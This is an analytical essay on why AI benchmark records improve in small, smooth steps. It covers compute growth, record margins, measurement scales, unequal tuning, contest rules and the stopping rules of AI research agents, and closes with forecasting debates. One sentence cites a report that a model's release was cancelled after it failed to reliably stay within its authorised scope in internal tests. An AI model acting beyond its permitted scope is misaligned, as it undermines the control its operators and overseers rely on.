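Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much individual inventions contributed. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team varied one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. All the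 tested changes together cut compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped.

A rough calculation shows how such savings would appear as record margins. In these experiments, the part of the prediction error that training can remove was proportional to

C^(−0.093),

where C is the compute spent on training. An invention that halves the compute needed is worth as much as a doubling of C. Since 2^(−0.093) is about 0.94, it lowers the removable error by 6%. Most of the inventions would therefore have produced a narrow win even if their authors had worked to the limit.

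Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. By the same formula, that growth reduces the removable error by about 12% a year without any new ideas. The error here is prediction error on text, so the percentages don't carry over to ImageNet, but steady growth in compute would have a similar smoothing effect there.

### One advance that grows with compute

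By far the largest change in the study was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loose error target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. By the calculation above, that lowers the removable error by a third, which would be a clear jump on a record curve.

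For the whole period up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain from algorithmic progress. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better way of dividing compute between larger networks and more training text contributed 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the two largest changes account for 88% of the progress. They conclude that algorithmic progress looks more punctuated than a smooth exponential trend.

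They attribute the smooth trend to steady growth in compute, which increased the transformer's advantage as it grew. They illustrate this with a series of transformers that share one design and differ only in compute. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. A single invention can therefore produce years of apparently steady algorithmic progress.

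Growing compute can also make a large advance enter the record gradually, as the stop-at-threshold effect does. In this case, the inventors couldn't have shown the method's full benefit at the start, because nobody had enough compute. Rerunning the method with its original compute would distinguish the two explanations. A score close to the published one would suggest that compute was the limit, while a much better score would suggest that the inventors stopped improving the method early.

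The size of the transformer's contribution is uncertain. The networks in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the team extrapolated far beyond that to get the figures for 2023. The team did not test improvements in training data, and its total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. It also acknowledges that better settings might improve the LSTM, which would shrink the transformer's lead.

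### Points, logarithms and odds

The choice of scale can make the same results look steady or slowing. Suppose the record error on a benchmark starts at 80% and halves every year. The table shows each year's progress in percentage points, in the natural logarithm of the error, and in the log-odds of a correct answer. The odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones.

| Error | Fall in points | Fall in log error | Odds of a correct answer | Rise in log-odds |
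|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | – | – | 1 to 4 | – |
| 40% | 40 | 0.69 | 3 to 2 | 1.79 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.69 | 4 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.69 | 9 to 1 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.69 | 19 to 1 | 0.75 |

In points, progress seems to have almost stopped by the last year, but on the logarithmic scale it is perfectly steady. In log-odds it slows sharply at first and then settles into a nearly steady pace, because at low error rates the share of correct answers barely changes and the odds depend almost entirely on the error. Which scale is right can't be calculated, because it depends on whether halving an error of 10% is as much of an achievement as halving one of 80%.

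Wrong labels distort the logarithmic scale too. Suppose they add 2 percentage points to every system's error, and the real error halves each year from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%. The measured error then goes from 10% to 6%, 4% and 3%. It falls by 40%, then 33%, then 25%, so progress seems to slow when it hasn't. Subtracting the 2 points would correct this, but only if researchers know how many labels are wrong.

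If record margins are small because of the ceiling, they should widen once the chart uses log-odds and allows for wrong labels, but if teams are stopping early, the margins should stay small on every scale. The batch normalisation margin does stay small. Even if wrong labels accounted for 2 of the 4.94 percentage points of error, the relative reduction in the remaining error would be only about 4%.

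### Combining many benchmarks

A single benchmark distinguishes well between systems only in the middle of its range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model has a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, such that

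score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

log(score / (1 − score)) = α × (C − D),

so on any one benchmark, equal gains in capability are equal steps in log-odds.

A benchmark's slope determines how sudden steady progress looks. Suppose capability starts level with the benchmark's difficulty and rises by half a unit a year. With a slope of 1, the score rises from 50% to 62%, 73% and 82% over three years. With a slope of 4, it rises from 50% to 88%, 98% and 99.8%, which looks like a breakthrough followed by stagnation. A jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability.

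The method estimates difficulty from models that have taken more than one test. For example, Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice set for a school mathematics competition, but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, FrontierMath would be 2.7 units more difficult. A model that took only one of these tests could then go on the same scale as a model that took only the other. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

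On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best fit with a single change in pace has the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. But in simulations where progress never sped up, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the team recommends using it alongside other evidence.

The index reduces the ceiling problem but relies on a strong assumption. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at any level. This holds only if the same type of S-shaped curve fits every benchmark. A different curve could rank models in much the same order but change the distances between them, and a record curve's smoothness depends on those distances. Combining benchmarks also smooths the curve somewhat, because a jump on one benchmark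 has less effect on the total. If a developer stops early, the index can't recover the higher scores the developer's model might have reached.

### Gains that shrink in a fair comparison

Researchers can make a new method look stronger than it is by comparing it with a badly tuned competing method or publishing only their luckiest run. A series of such results can make reported scores climb steadily while the methods hardly improve.

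Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that comparisons were often unfair in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, for example for image search. Many papers reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. Some papers used a better starting network than the methods they compared against. On a standard set of bird photographs, the choice of network changed accuracy by up to ten points before any metric learning took place. Most papers also chose their settings by checking scores on the test images, and many copied very low scores for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running them properly.

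The team then tested 14 methods under the same conditions. Each started from the same network and had 50 rounds of automatic tuning, which used only the training images. The researchers trained each method ten times with its best settings and averaged the results. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss was the most accurate, choosing a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time. It scored 81.8% on car photographs, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method, and 73.1% on product photographs, compared with 76.2%. The newer methods' real advantage was therefore less than 5% in relative terms on cars and products, and they had no advantage on birds.

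The repeated runs also show how much luck can affect a score. The published uncertainty for the contrastive loss on birds implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about 0.4 points. A team that trained the same system ten times and reported only the best run would gain about 0.7 points by chance. Many improvements in the field were only a few points, and most papers did not report uncertainty.

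Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, had a similar problem. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, compared neural-network methods from leading conferences with older techniques. They could reproduce the results of 12 methods, and simple techniques outperformed 11 of them. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), a related study of 18 papers, explains that the error spreads because, once a neural method has beaten a weak baseline, later researchers use that method as their baseline instead of the strong older technique.

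A more recent case concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Many papers claimed that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For all but the largest size, they tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until further changes stopped helping. They found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimisers. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for the largest models the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

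Later work disputed that the speed advantage declines with model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that three new optimisers, including Muon, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Its experiments used specific rules to adapt the settings as the models grew. Wen and colleagues had estimated their settings for the largest models from smaller ones, so they may have underrated the new optimisers at that size. Both papers still put the real advantage below a factor of two.

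These replication studies can't show how common inflated gains are, because researchers tend to re-examine fields they already suspect. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists more cases, including an LSTM design from 1997 that beat newer language models once researchers tuned it. But the transformer kept a large lead over a tuned LSTM in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

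### Telling the explanations apart

The metric-learning result is weaker evidence of early stopping than it first appears. The contrastive loss could do far better than its published scores, but many of those low scores came from later authors who ran the method badly, rather than from inventors who stopped once they had a record. A fair test has to start from the score that the method's inventors published and rerun both the old and new methods.

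Suppose the old record error was 5.0% and a new method lowered it to 4.8%. Researchers then retune both methods with equal effort and the compute available at the time. If the errors fall to 4.9% and 3.9%, the new method was a large advance and its authors stopped tuning it well short of what it could achieve. If both fall to 4.7%, the new method was no advance. If they barely change, the original margin of 0.2 percentage points was accurate.

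Equal effort is hard to guarantee because the right settings may take years to find. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, an older optimiser, using batches of more than 128 examples. Yet they cite other researchers who found only a very small gap between SGD and a newer optimiser with the right settings. A failed attempt to improve an old method is therefore weaker evidence of what the method can do than a successful one.

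More than one explanation can apply at once, and the same method can fit different explanations depending on the comparison. Batch normalisation alone lowered Ioffe and Szegedy's top-1 error by about the same percentage as the record margin, which is consistent with a small advance. With all their other changes, the error fell by 9%, which makes early stopping a more plausible explanation.

| Explanation | Record margins | Gain over the team's own baseline | Old and new methods rerun with equal effort |
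|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Narrow, even for major methods | Much larger than the record margin, even with a strong baseline | New method's lead grows, with no extra compute |
| Growing compute | Narrow if budgets rise steadily | Small when both systems use the same compute | Old method nearly catches up when it gets the new compute |
| Many small advances | Mostly narrow | Small, close to the record margin | Lead stays small |
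| One advance that grows with compute | Narrow at first, then a long run of records | Larger at higher compute | Lead grows only when both methods get more compute |
| Ceiling or wrong labels | Narrow in points, wider in log-odds after correcting the labels | Also narrow in points | Lead stays the same in points |
| Weak baselines, unequal tuning or luck | Often within the range of chance | Large in the paper | Lead shrinks or disappears |

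## When is the effect weaker?

Systems can beat records by wider margins when going further takes little effort, when the score to beat is secret, or when their builders weren't working on the benchmark at all. The same may be true when researchers hand the work to AI agents, whose stopping rules they write in advance.

### ResNet and easy gains

*Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* lists ResNet as a probable exception to the stop-at-threshold effect. ResNet won by a wide margin because of a change in how the network's layers connect.

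A deeper network can in principle do anything a shallower one can, since the extra layers could copy their input, but training often failed to find that solution. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained two conventional networks, and the one with 34 layers had a top-1 error of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for the one with 18. The deeper network also made more mistakes on its own training images, so memorising them was not the cause of its higher error.

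Their remedy was a shortcut around every few layers. If x is the input to a block of layers and F(x) is what the layers compute, the output of the block is

y = x + F(x).

Suppose a block receives 5.0 and the ideal output is 5.1. A conventional block has to learn to produce 5.1, while a residual block only has to learn the extra 0.1. If the residual block has nothing useful to add, training can push F(x) towards zero, and the input passes through unchanged. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network stayed at 27.9%.

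The team could now lower the error further by adding layers. On the validation images, single networks had top-5 errors of 5.25% with 50 layers, 4.60% with 101 and 4.49% with 152. Even the deepest needed fewer operations per image than the much shallower VGG networks of 2014. The 101-layer network alone beat the batch-normalised ensemble, which had an error of 4.9% on the same images. If the team had only wanted the record, it could have published at that point. Instead, it went on to 152 layers and averaged six networks to reach the 3.57% test error that won the 2015 contest.

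ResNet's error rate was more than a percentage point below that of every earlier paper. The winning error fell by only 16% in the next contest, so ResNet also left fewer easy improvements than a method whose authors stop once they set a record.

However, ResNet is a less clear exception than it seems, because the runner-up, ReCeption, almost matched it, apparently without residual connections. Both teams beat the batch normalisation result by more than a point using different methods, so the ease of adding layers can't be the whole explanation. Both had also worked for months towards a contest in which neither could see the other's score.

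### Contests that hide the score to beat

ImageNet contestants knew the previous winners' error rates, had any published papers, and could measure their own progress on labelled validation images, so a team could tell that it had passed the old record. But it could not tell whether it was about to win because, as Russakovsky and colleagues describe the procedure, the organisers revealed the test results only at the end of the competition period.

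The effect is weaker when rivals' scores are hidden. Every extra step then raises a team's chance of winning, so a larger reward F encourages the team to go further. With an open record, a larger F does not do this.

The invented team from the earlier example starts at 5.3% error and improves in steps of 0.15 points, each taking longer than the last. Suppose first place is worth twenty weeks of work, and the best rival's error is equally likely to be anywhere between 4.0% and 5.0%. Each step within that range adds 15 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is worth three weeks. The better score is worth another half-week regardless of who wins, so the step is worth 3.5 weeks in total. The team continues to 4.10%, because even the last step to get there takes only 2.75 weeks. With an open record at 5.0% and the same reward, it would have stopped at 4.85%.

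The 2015 localisation task fits this account. If the ResNet team had known that the runner-up's error was 12.3%, it could have stopped at 12% instead of 9% and still won.

Hidden scores don't guarantee a wide margin, though. The 2016 winner only narrowly beat a paper from that February. A method may have little improvement left, and a contest deadline forces every team to stop on the same day. The yearly winners' large reductions are weak evidence that hidden scores widen margins, because they cover more months of work than the gap between two papers.

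Rewards that rise with the size of the gain also encourage teams to keep improving after they pass the threshold. For open challenges, Zanolini and Le prefer a rule that rewards only progress, which raises the value of each further step rather than the value of first place.

Researchers who publish papers also face hidden rivals, but they can respond by publishing sooner. Suppose that each week there is a 5% chance that somebody else takes the record, and that the record is worth ten weeks of work. Waiting another week then loses the equivalent of half a week of work on average, which is as much as they would gain from an extra step in the original example. A contest team gains nothing by finishing early, so it can protect itself only by improving its score.

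A wide margin does give authors some protection if a rival publishes while they are still writing. The batch normalisation paper, for example, still had a record after Microsoft published first. A cautious team might therefore improve its result a little more before publishing. But this benefit lasts only until the team publishes, while the risk of being overtaken grows with every week of extra work. Fear of rivals should usually make margins smaller in papers and larger in contests.

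### Models that others test

The effect is weaker for general-purpose language models, because a laboratory trains the model once and then tests it on dozens of benchmarks. Outside organisations also test it, sometimes on tasks the laboratory has never seen. The developers can't stop improving the model on each benchmark separately once it beats that benchmark's record, so its margins over the old records need not be small.

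ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example. It consists of game-like environments whose rules a system has to work out by acting in them, and people can solve every one. When the benchmark was released in March, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation later reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

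| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 29.7 | 4.5 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |

The two rises are about equal in points, but the first is more than three times as large in log-odds. Both are far larger than usual. In Erdil and Sevilla's data, a typical first improvement on a benchmark was about 0.21 in log-odds, and few were above 1.5. Other models may have set smaller records between these dates, which would make the individual margins narrower. Even so, the rise between March and July equals more than twenty typical improvements.

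The September score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of earlier steps. Comparing the March score with the 99.9% would therefore mix progress in models with a change in test conditions.

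General ability can rise steadily while scores on one benchmark jump. Epoch AI's capability index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, close to the index's recent pace. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that wide margins are possible when developers finish a model before the test, but a benchmark whose scores rise steeply with ability would also produce them.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have risen just as quickly. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

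The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. The first used the original 50 problems, and the second used a set of 43 that Epoch AI published in June 2026, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A capable model would have lost marks on the old set wherever the official answer was wrong, so corrections may explain part of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%, but they can't plausibly explain most of it. However, the two scores are fourteen months apart, and other models set records in between, so the comparison shows how fast scores rose but is weak evidence about the size of individual record margins.

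### Do release dates create a new threshold?

Laboratories pay attention to particular benchmarks. OpenAI designed part of the software behind the 99.9% result and wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". A developer that knows which tests will receive attention can train for them, so an outside test may not be a surprise.

Developers also decide when to release a model, which could bring the stopping problem back. A laboratory might keep training until its model beat a rival's best-known scores and then release it immediately. Its lead would be narrow on those benchmarks but could be of any size on benchmarks it had not watched. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was more than twice the July result, which doesn't fit a release timed to pass that score, though the laboratory might have been watching a different benchmark.

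Safety concerns can also affect release dates. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a decision could keep a higher score off the public record, but the developer would be withholding a system that already exists, for a reason unrelated to a rival's score.

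These cases provide no evidence that laboratories release a model as soon as it passes a rival, though they don't rule it out. The best test would use a laboratory's internal scores from the weeks before each launch. If the laboratory regularly launched models within days of their passing a rival's score, while they were still improving quickly, the rival's score would be acting as a threshold.

### AI agents with written stopping rules

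An AI research agent is a language model that proposes changes, runs experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. Its operators usually have to specify when it should stop, so it is easier to examine why it stopped than why a human team did.

Many of these rules limit effort regardless of the score. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes runs that continue until they use up a shared budget. A session can end when the agent gets stuck, but another then begins. *PerovAgent* (2026), a system that designs molecules to coat tiny crystals, instructs its agent to stop only when its budget is nearly gone or several rounds of refinement have brought no improvement. Neither rule includes passing a record as a reason to stop.

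*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which covers aerospace control problems, has the clearest rule for stopping at a target. The agent may stop once it has genuinely met its target. Otherwise, it must complete at least six experiments and vary at least four aspects of the design before it can give up. This is almost exactly the behaviour the stop-at-threshold effect assumes.

Reaching a target can also lead an agent to do more work, which is the opposite of what happens in the stopping model. In *AutoResearch* (2026), the system compared its progress on three prediction tasks with targets set in advance. Its accuracy at predicting Titanic survivors rose from 82.2% to 84.3%, above the target of 83.0%, so the system decided to scale up the work. On a task about disaster-related tweets, its score rose from 0.763 to 0.805, but the system gave up because the target was 0.835 and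 the last changes had added little.

### What agents did after passing the record

In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 AI agents spent nearly twelve days trying to set up a language model without training it. The agents could copy or adapt information from 141 existing models. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower was better. A random starting point scored 3.39, and the instructions set a target below 2.5.

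The agents passed the target with a score of 2.128, less than an hour and a half after their first scored attempt. They reached 1.93 within hours and 1.899 by the end. The first 18 of 1,124 scored results produced about 98% of the total improvement. Whenever an agent ended its session, a program started another, so passing the target could not end the project.

Even without early stopping, most of the records were tiny improvements. The run produced 232 new best scores, at least 214 of them after the first 18 results. Together, those later records improved the score by only 0.031, an average of at most 0.00015 each, which is less than the usual difference between two types of graphics processor. The agents had instructions to make one change at a time and publish the result. Frequent publication and shrinking returns can therefore produce a long series of narrow records, while the original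 jump remains easy to see.

In *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a system worked on each problem for a set number of rounds, with a spending limit on each agent. One problem was to adapt programs to a quantum computer in which only some pairs of qubits, the basic units of data, can interact directly. Software has to add operations to move data around, and adding fewer is better. The widely used SABRE method added 68,559 operations in its original results. The agents reduced this to 36,435, then 24,228, 12,261 and finally 12,087.

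The SABRE figure was an easy target, since another standard tool, pytket, needed only 35,685 on the same inputs, so the table uses pytket's result as the one to beat. It also includes two of Ganesan's other quantum computing problems: preparing an error-protected state in the fewest successive layers of operations, and writing a quantum state as a sum of the fewest simple terms. The last column gives the share of the final margin that the agents found after first passing the old result or target.

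| Problem | Old result or target | First result past it | Final result | Found after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model setup, bits per byte | 2.5 | 2.128 | 1.899 | 38% |
| Qubit routing, added operations | 35,685 | 24,228 | 12,087 | 51% |
| State preparation, layers with 44 gates | 8 | 7 | 6 | 50% |
| Quantum state, number of terms | 12 | 11 | 10 | 50% |

If the agents had stopped as soon as they passed, they would have lost between about 40% and 50% of each final margin. The rest would still have appeared because the first successful steps were large. This supports the model's requirement that improvements come in small pieces, since a stopping rule can hide very little of an advance that arrives in one or two steps.

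In the state-preparation problem, the agent reached seven layers in about a second and six within a minute. It then searched for a circuit with five layers and for one with 43 gates, but found neither. The failed search suggests that six layers and 44 gates were close to the best the method could achieve, which is the kind of evidence most papers lack.

However, these are selected successes, and two come from single steps on a scale of whole numbers. Ganesan also developed the system, and in the routing work he started new sessions and gave them notes on what earlier ones had tried, so a human made some of the decisions to continue after a success. The agents' routing programs also took minutes to an hour of computing time per circuit, while the standard tools took seconds to minutes.

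Some of the same system's agents did very little when they began with a record. On a problem about sorting networks, which sort inputs through fixed comparisons, two of six agents judged further work hopeless and returned the existing record without running a new search. In the stopping model, this would count as giving up before a win, because neither agent had yet earned anything by passing the record.

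Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, reported 120 records in mathematics and optimisation by an agent with a separate budget for each problem. Before each search, they fixed the smallest improvement that would count. A packing of 34 pentagons beat the old result by 0.0445%, while the agent narrowed the known range for a constant in a chess-queen problem by a factor of about 84. If the agent generally stopped at the minimum gain, gains as large as the second should be rare. The old packing may already have been close to the limit, so the small gain there is not evidence of early stopping.

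Leaderboard rules can still favour small steps. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (2026) describes a leaderboard on which a new leader must beat the old score by a minimum amount. The organisers set this minimum low to encourage gradual improvement, but high enough to exclude rounding differences. An agent aiming only for first place could stop just above the minimum, and another could then do the same.

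### Agents can stop early too

Agents given a large budget may not use all of it. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 16 hours and $500 to improve a language model by designing its training data, and let them decide when to finish. The median run took 6.6 hours and cost about $63, so most agents stopped well within their limits, even though they had no published record to beat.

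The runs also continued after their first success, and 23 of the 24 continued even after reaching their best score. Eighteen of these ended with a worse attempt, and the other five only matched their best. On a set of school competition problems, one agent stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%. Stopping early would have missed this improvement. For many other runs, though, work after the best score only added to the cost.

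Some developers have added controls to stop agents from finishing too soon. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a separate program checks whether the agent has searched thoroughly enough. In one run, an agent tried to finish with a result so close to the baseline that the difference could have been chance, and the program made it continue. In another, the extra search found nothing better, so the baseline was kept. An agent can therefore stop early because of its own judgement, without the academic rewards that might tempt a human researcher to do so.

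An agent can also have a good statistical reason to stop. To allow for lucky results, a careful evaluator demands stronger evidence as the number of trials grows. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) compares a fixed budget with a rule that ends the search once the required standard has stayed at or above the best result for a set number of trials. When the standard rises with more trials, an agent with a good result may weaken its case by continuing. Stricter checks for luck could therefore make early stopping more common.

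Scoring rules can also reward a program for stopping with a slightly worse answer. Huang and colleagues tested a cheaper version of their agent on 30 optimisation tasks, scored on the quality of the answer and the speed of the program that found it. The cheaper agent's programs typically finished in 2.9 seconds, while those written by the coding agent Codex took 9.3. Codex found the better answer in 61 of 119 comparable cases and the cheaper agent in only 18, but the cheaper agent had the higher total score.

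The most direct sign of threshold behaviour comes from *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), where agents had to make a language model as small as possible while keeping its prediction error, in bits per byte, below a fixed limit. Sequential Search, a simple method that tests one change at a time, produced these models in 30 runs per limit.

| Error had to stay below | Final error | Parameters |
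|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.0195 | 26.5 million |
| 1.05 | 1.0497 | 18.9 million |
| 2.0 | 1.9963 | 0.7 million |

All three models met the error limit by less than 0.004, although the agents were clearly able to build more accurate ones. Accuracy beyond the limit did not improve the score, but a smaller model did, so the agents gave up extra accuracy to reduce size. This is a stronger effect than merely stopping at the limit, because the larger model needed for more accuracy would have worsened the score. The pattern did not hold when Chen and colleagues used a different method, Beam Search, which develops up to four programs at once. With that method, the loosest limit, 2.0, produced a model with an error of 1.50.

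## What can a smooth record curve tell a forecaster?

Early stopping hardly affects forecasts of the next published record, but it biases estimates of how well the best methods could do if fully developed. In the invented run of eight records, the error falls by 0.15 points every two months, so extending a line through the first few records predicts the next ones correctly. But when the record is 4.85%, the method that set it could already reach 3.80%, a level the line doesn't reach for another fourteen months.

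In the example, the gap between the record and the attainable score starts at 1.05 points and shrinks to nothing. The record understates progress when the new method arrives, then overstates it for the next fourteen months, as the record keeps falling while the attainable score stays the same. If the gap were constant, the record would still show the pace of progress.

### How predictable is the next record?

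Erdil and Sevilla tested how well their model of shrinking margins predicts new records. For each of 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, they fitted the model to all but the last improvement and then predicted that one. Margins shrink by a power law in one version of the model and exponentially in the other. They compared both versions with a forecast of no improvement. The last column of the table gives large misses more weight.

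| Forecast | Average error | Error with large misses weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Exponential shrinkage | 10.8% | 17.3% |
| Power-law shrinkage | 10.6% | 16.9% |

The power-law version cut the average error by 37% compared with a forecast of no improvement, far more than chance would explain. The data could not show which version was better. The forecast of no improvement was also easy to beat, because it was wrong in every case: the test included only cases in which the record improved.

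A stronger baseline assumes that the next margin will resemble the last few. Erdil and Sevilla could make that comparison only for speedrunning, where the series are longer. The average error was 0.77% for predicting no improvement, 0.68% for a weighted average of past margins and 0.59% for the model. When large errors were given more weight, the model's lead over the average of past margins was small enough to be due to chance.

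The model also gives a wide range for any single record. If a benchmark's record error is 20% and its next improvement will be its tenth, the 95% range for the new record error is about 14% to 19.9%. The next improvement will probably be small, but a forecaster can't rule out one that removes more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

The benchmark test also doesn't predict when the next record will come. Erdil and Sevilla found that the intervals between records stay constant or grow slowly, both on benchmarks and in speedrunning. They would grow faster if records were the best of many random attempts made at a steady rate, because each record would be harder to beat than the last. A record that 10% of attempts would beat takes about ten more attempts to beat, and one that 5% would beat takes about twenty. On average, the waits would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record.

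A record curve could be smooth because teams stop soon after beating the record, since a narrow win leaves the next team plenty of room to improve. A field that attracts more people and computing power every year would also produce a smooth curve.

### Do steady margins mean there is room left?

Erdil and Sevilla also used their model to judge how much improvement was left. In the model, the typical margin of the t-th improvement is proportional to t^β. If β is below −1, the margins shrink so quickly that their total has a limit. With β at −2, for example, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If β is −1 or higher, the total grows without limit and the error rate can approach zero.

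The average β was −0.93 for speedrunning and −0.57 for machine-learning benchmarks. The benchmark results ran to November 2021, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were generally far from their lowest possible error. They expected margins to shrink faster eventually, since most benchmarks probably have some errors that no system can remove, but they saw no sign of this yet.

Early stopping weakens this conclusion. In the invented run, all eight margins are 0.15 points because each team stops once it beats the record by that much. A forecaster who took the steady margins as a sign of room for improvement would still expect more gains after the eighth record, when the method can't improve the score any further.

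### Would higher stakes bring the jumps back?

Greenblatt warns in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that smooth benchmarks may not mean smooth AI progress. This warning depends on incentives changing once investment is high. In the stopping model, extra money leads teams to go further past the record only if they are rewarded for each further improvement, not just for holding the record. A company that earns more from every gain in its system's ability has reason to take a new method to its limit, so the whole advance would appear at once.

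But taking methods to their limit produces jumps only if the field makes large discoveries. Greenblatt's argument therefore removes one reason to expect smooth progress without giving a reason to expect jumps.

The commenter who wrote that incentives add points to the curve without preventing jumps was mainly concerned with the period just before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Extra points earlier on the curve don't make the last steps less likely to be abrupt. According to the replies, ImageNet also tracked general progress in neural networks for only a few years, after which most progress happened elsewhere.

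Another commenter expects gradual progress because technologies usually jump early and improve slowly once they mature. The first aeroplane to fly more than a few kilometres was a sudden advance, while airliners now improve modestly each year. On this view, a jump to AGI is likely if AGI depends on a few key inventions nobody has made yet. If developers can reach AGI by enlarging existing systems, AI is already maturing, and a jump would need another cause, such as technology companies suddenly spending far more. The commenter asks why they would not have done so earlier.

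The same commenter sees little difference between the incentives behind ImageNet and those that will lead to AGI, since in both cases many people work hard for even tiny improvements on their target measure. This challenges Greenblatt's assumption that incentives will change, but it doesn't show that existing incentives make the attainable score improve smoothly.

Greenblatt answered that the discoveries themselves could cause a jump, because researchers may not find the simple and powerful ideas first. An idea may be much simpler than current methods and still be very hard to think of. He was unsure how likely this was, and granted that well-funded fields mostly seem to explore efficiently, with relativity in physics as a possible exception. Forecasters can't predict such a discovery from a record curve, whether or not authors stop early, because the curve contains only the results of ideas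 people have already had.

### Crowded fields and narrow wins

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had the same disagreement in a written conversation in November 2021 about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden leaps. Christiano said giant jumps would surprise him in any area where many people were already making slow, steady progress. He expected AI with the largest effects on the world to come from a crowded field, because areas worth a lot of money generally attract many people. On this view, more investment would make progress smoother, the opposite of Greenblatt's concern.

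Yudkowsky thought the crucial line of research might attract little investment until very late, and he doubted that a crowd of researchers would necessarily explore new ideas. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on machine translation, most of them applying known techniques or adding a tiny change that beat the record by 1.2% to get a publication. This resembles Greenblatt's account of narrow wins, but Yudkowsky was describing small ideas, while the stop-at-threshold effect needs large ideas that researchers leave half-finished.

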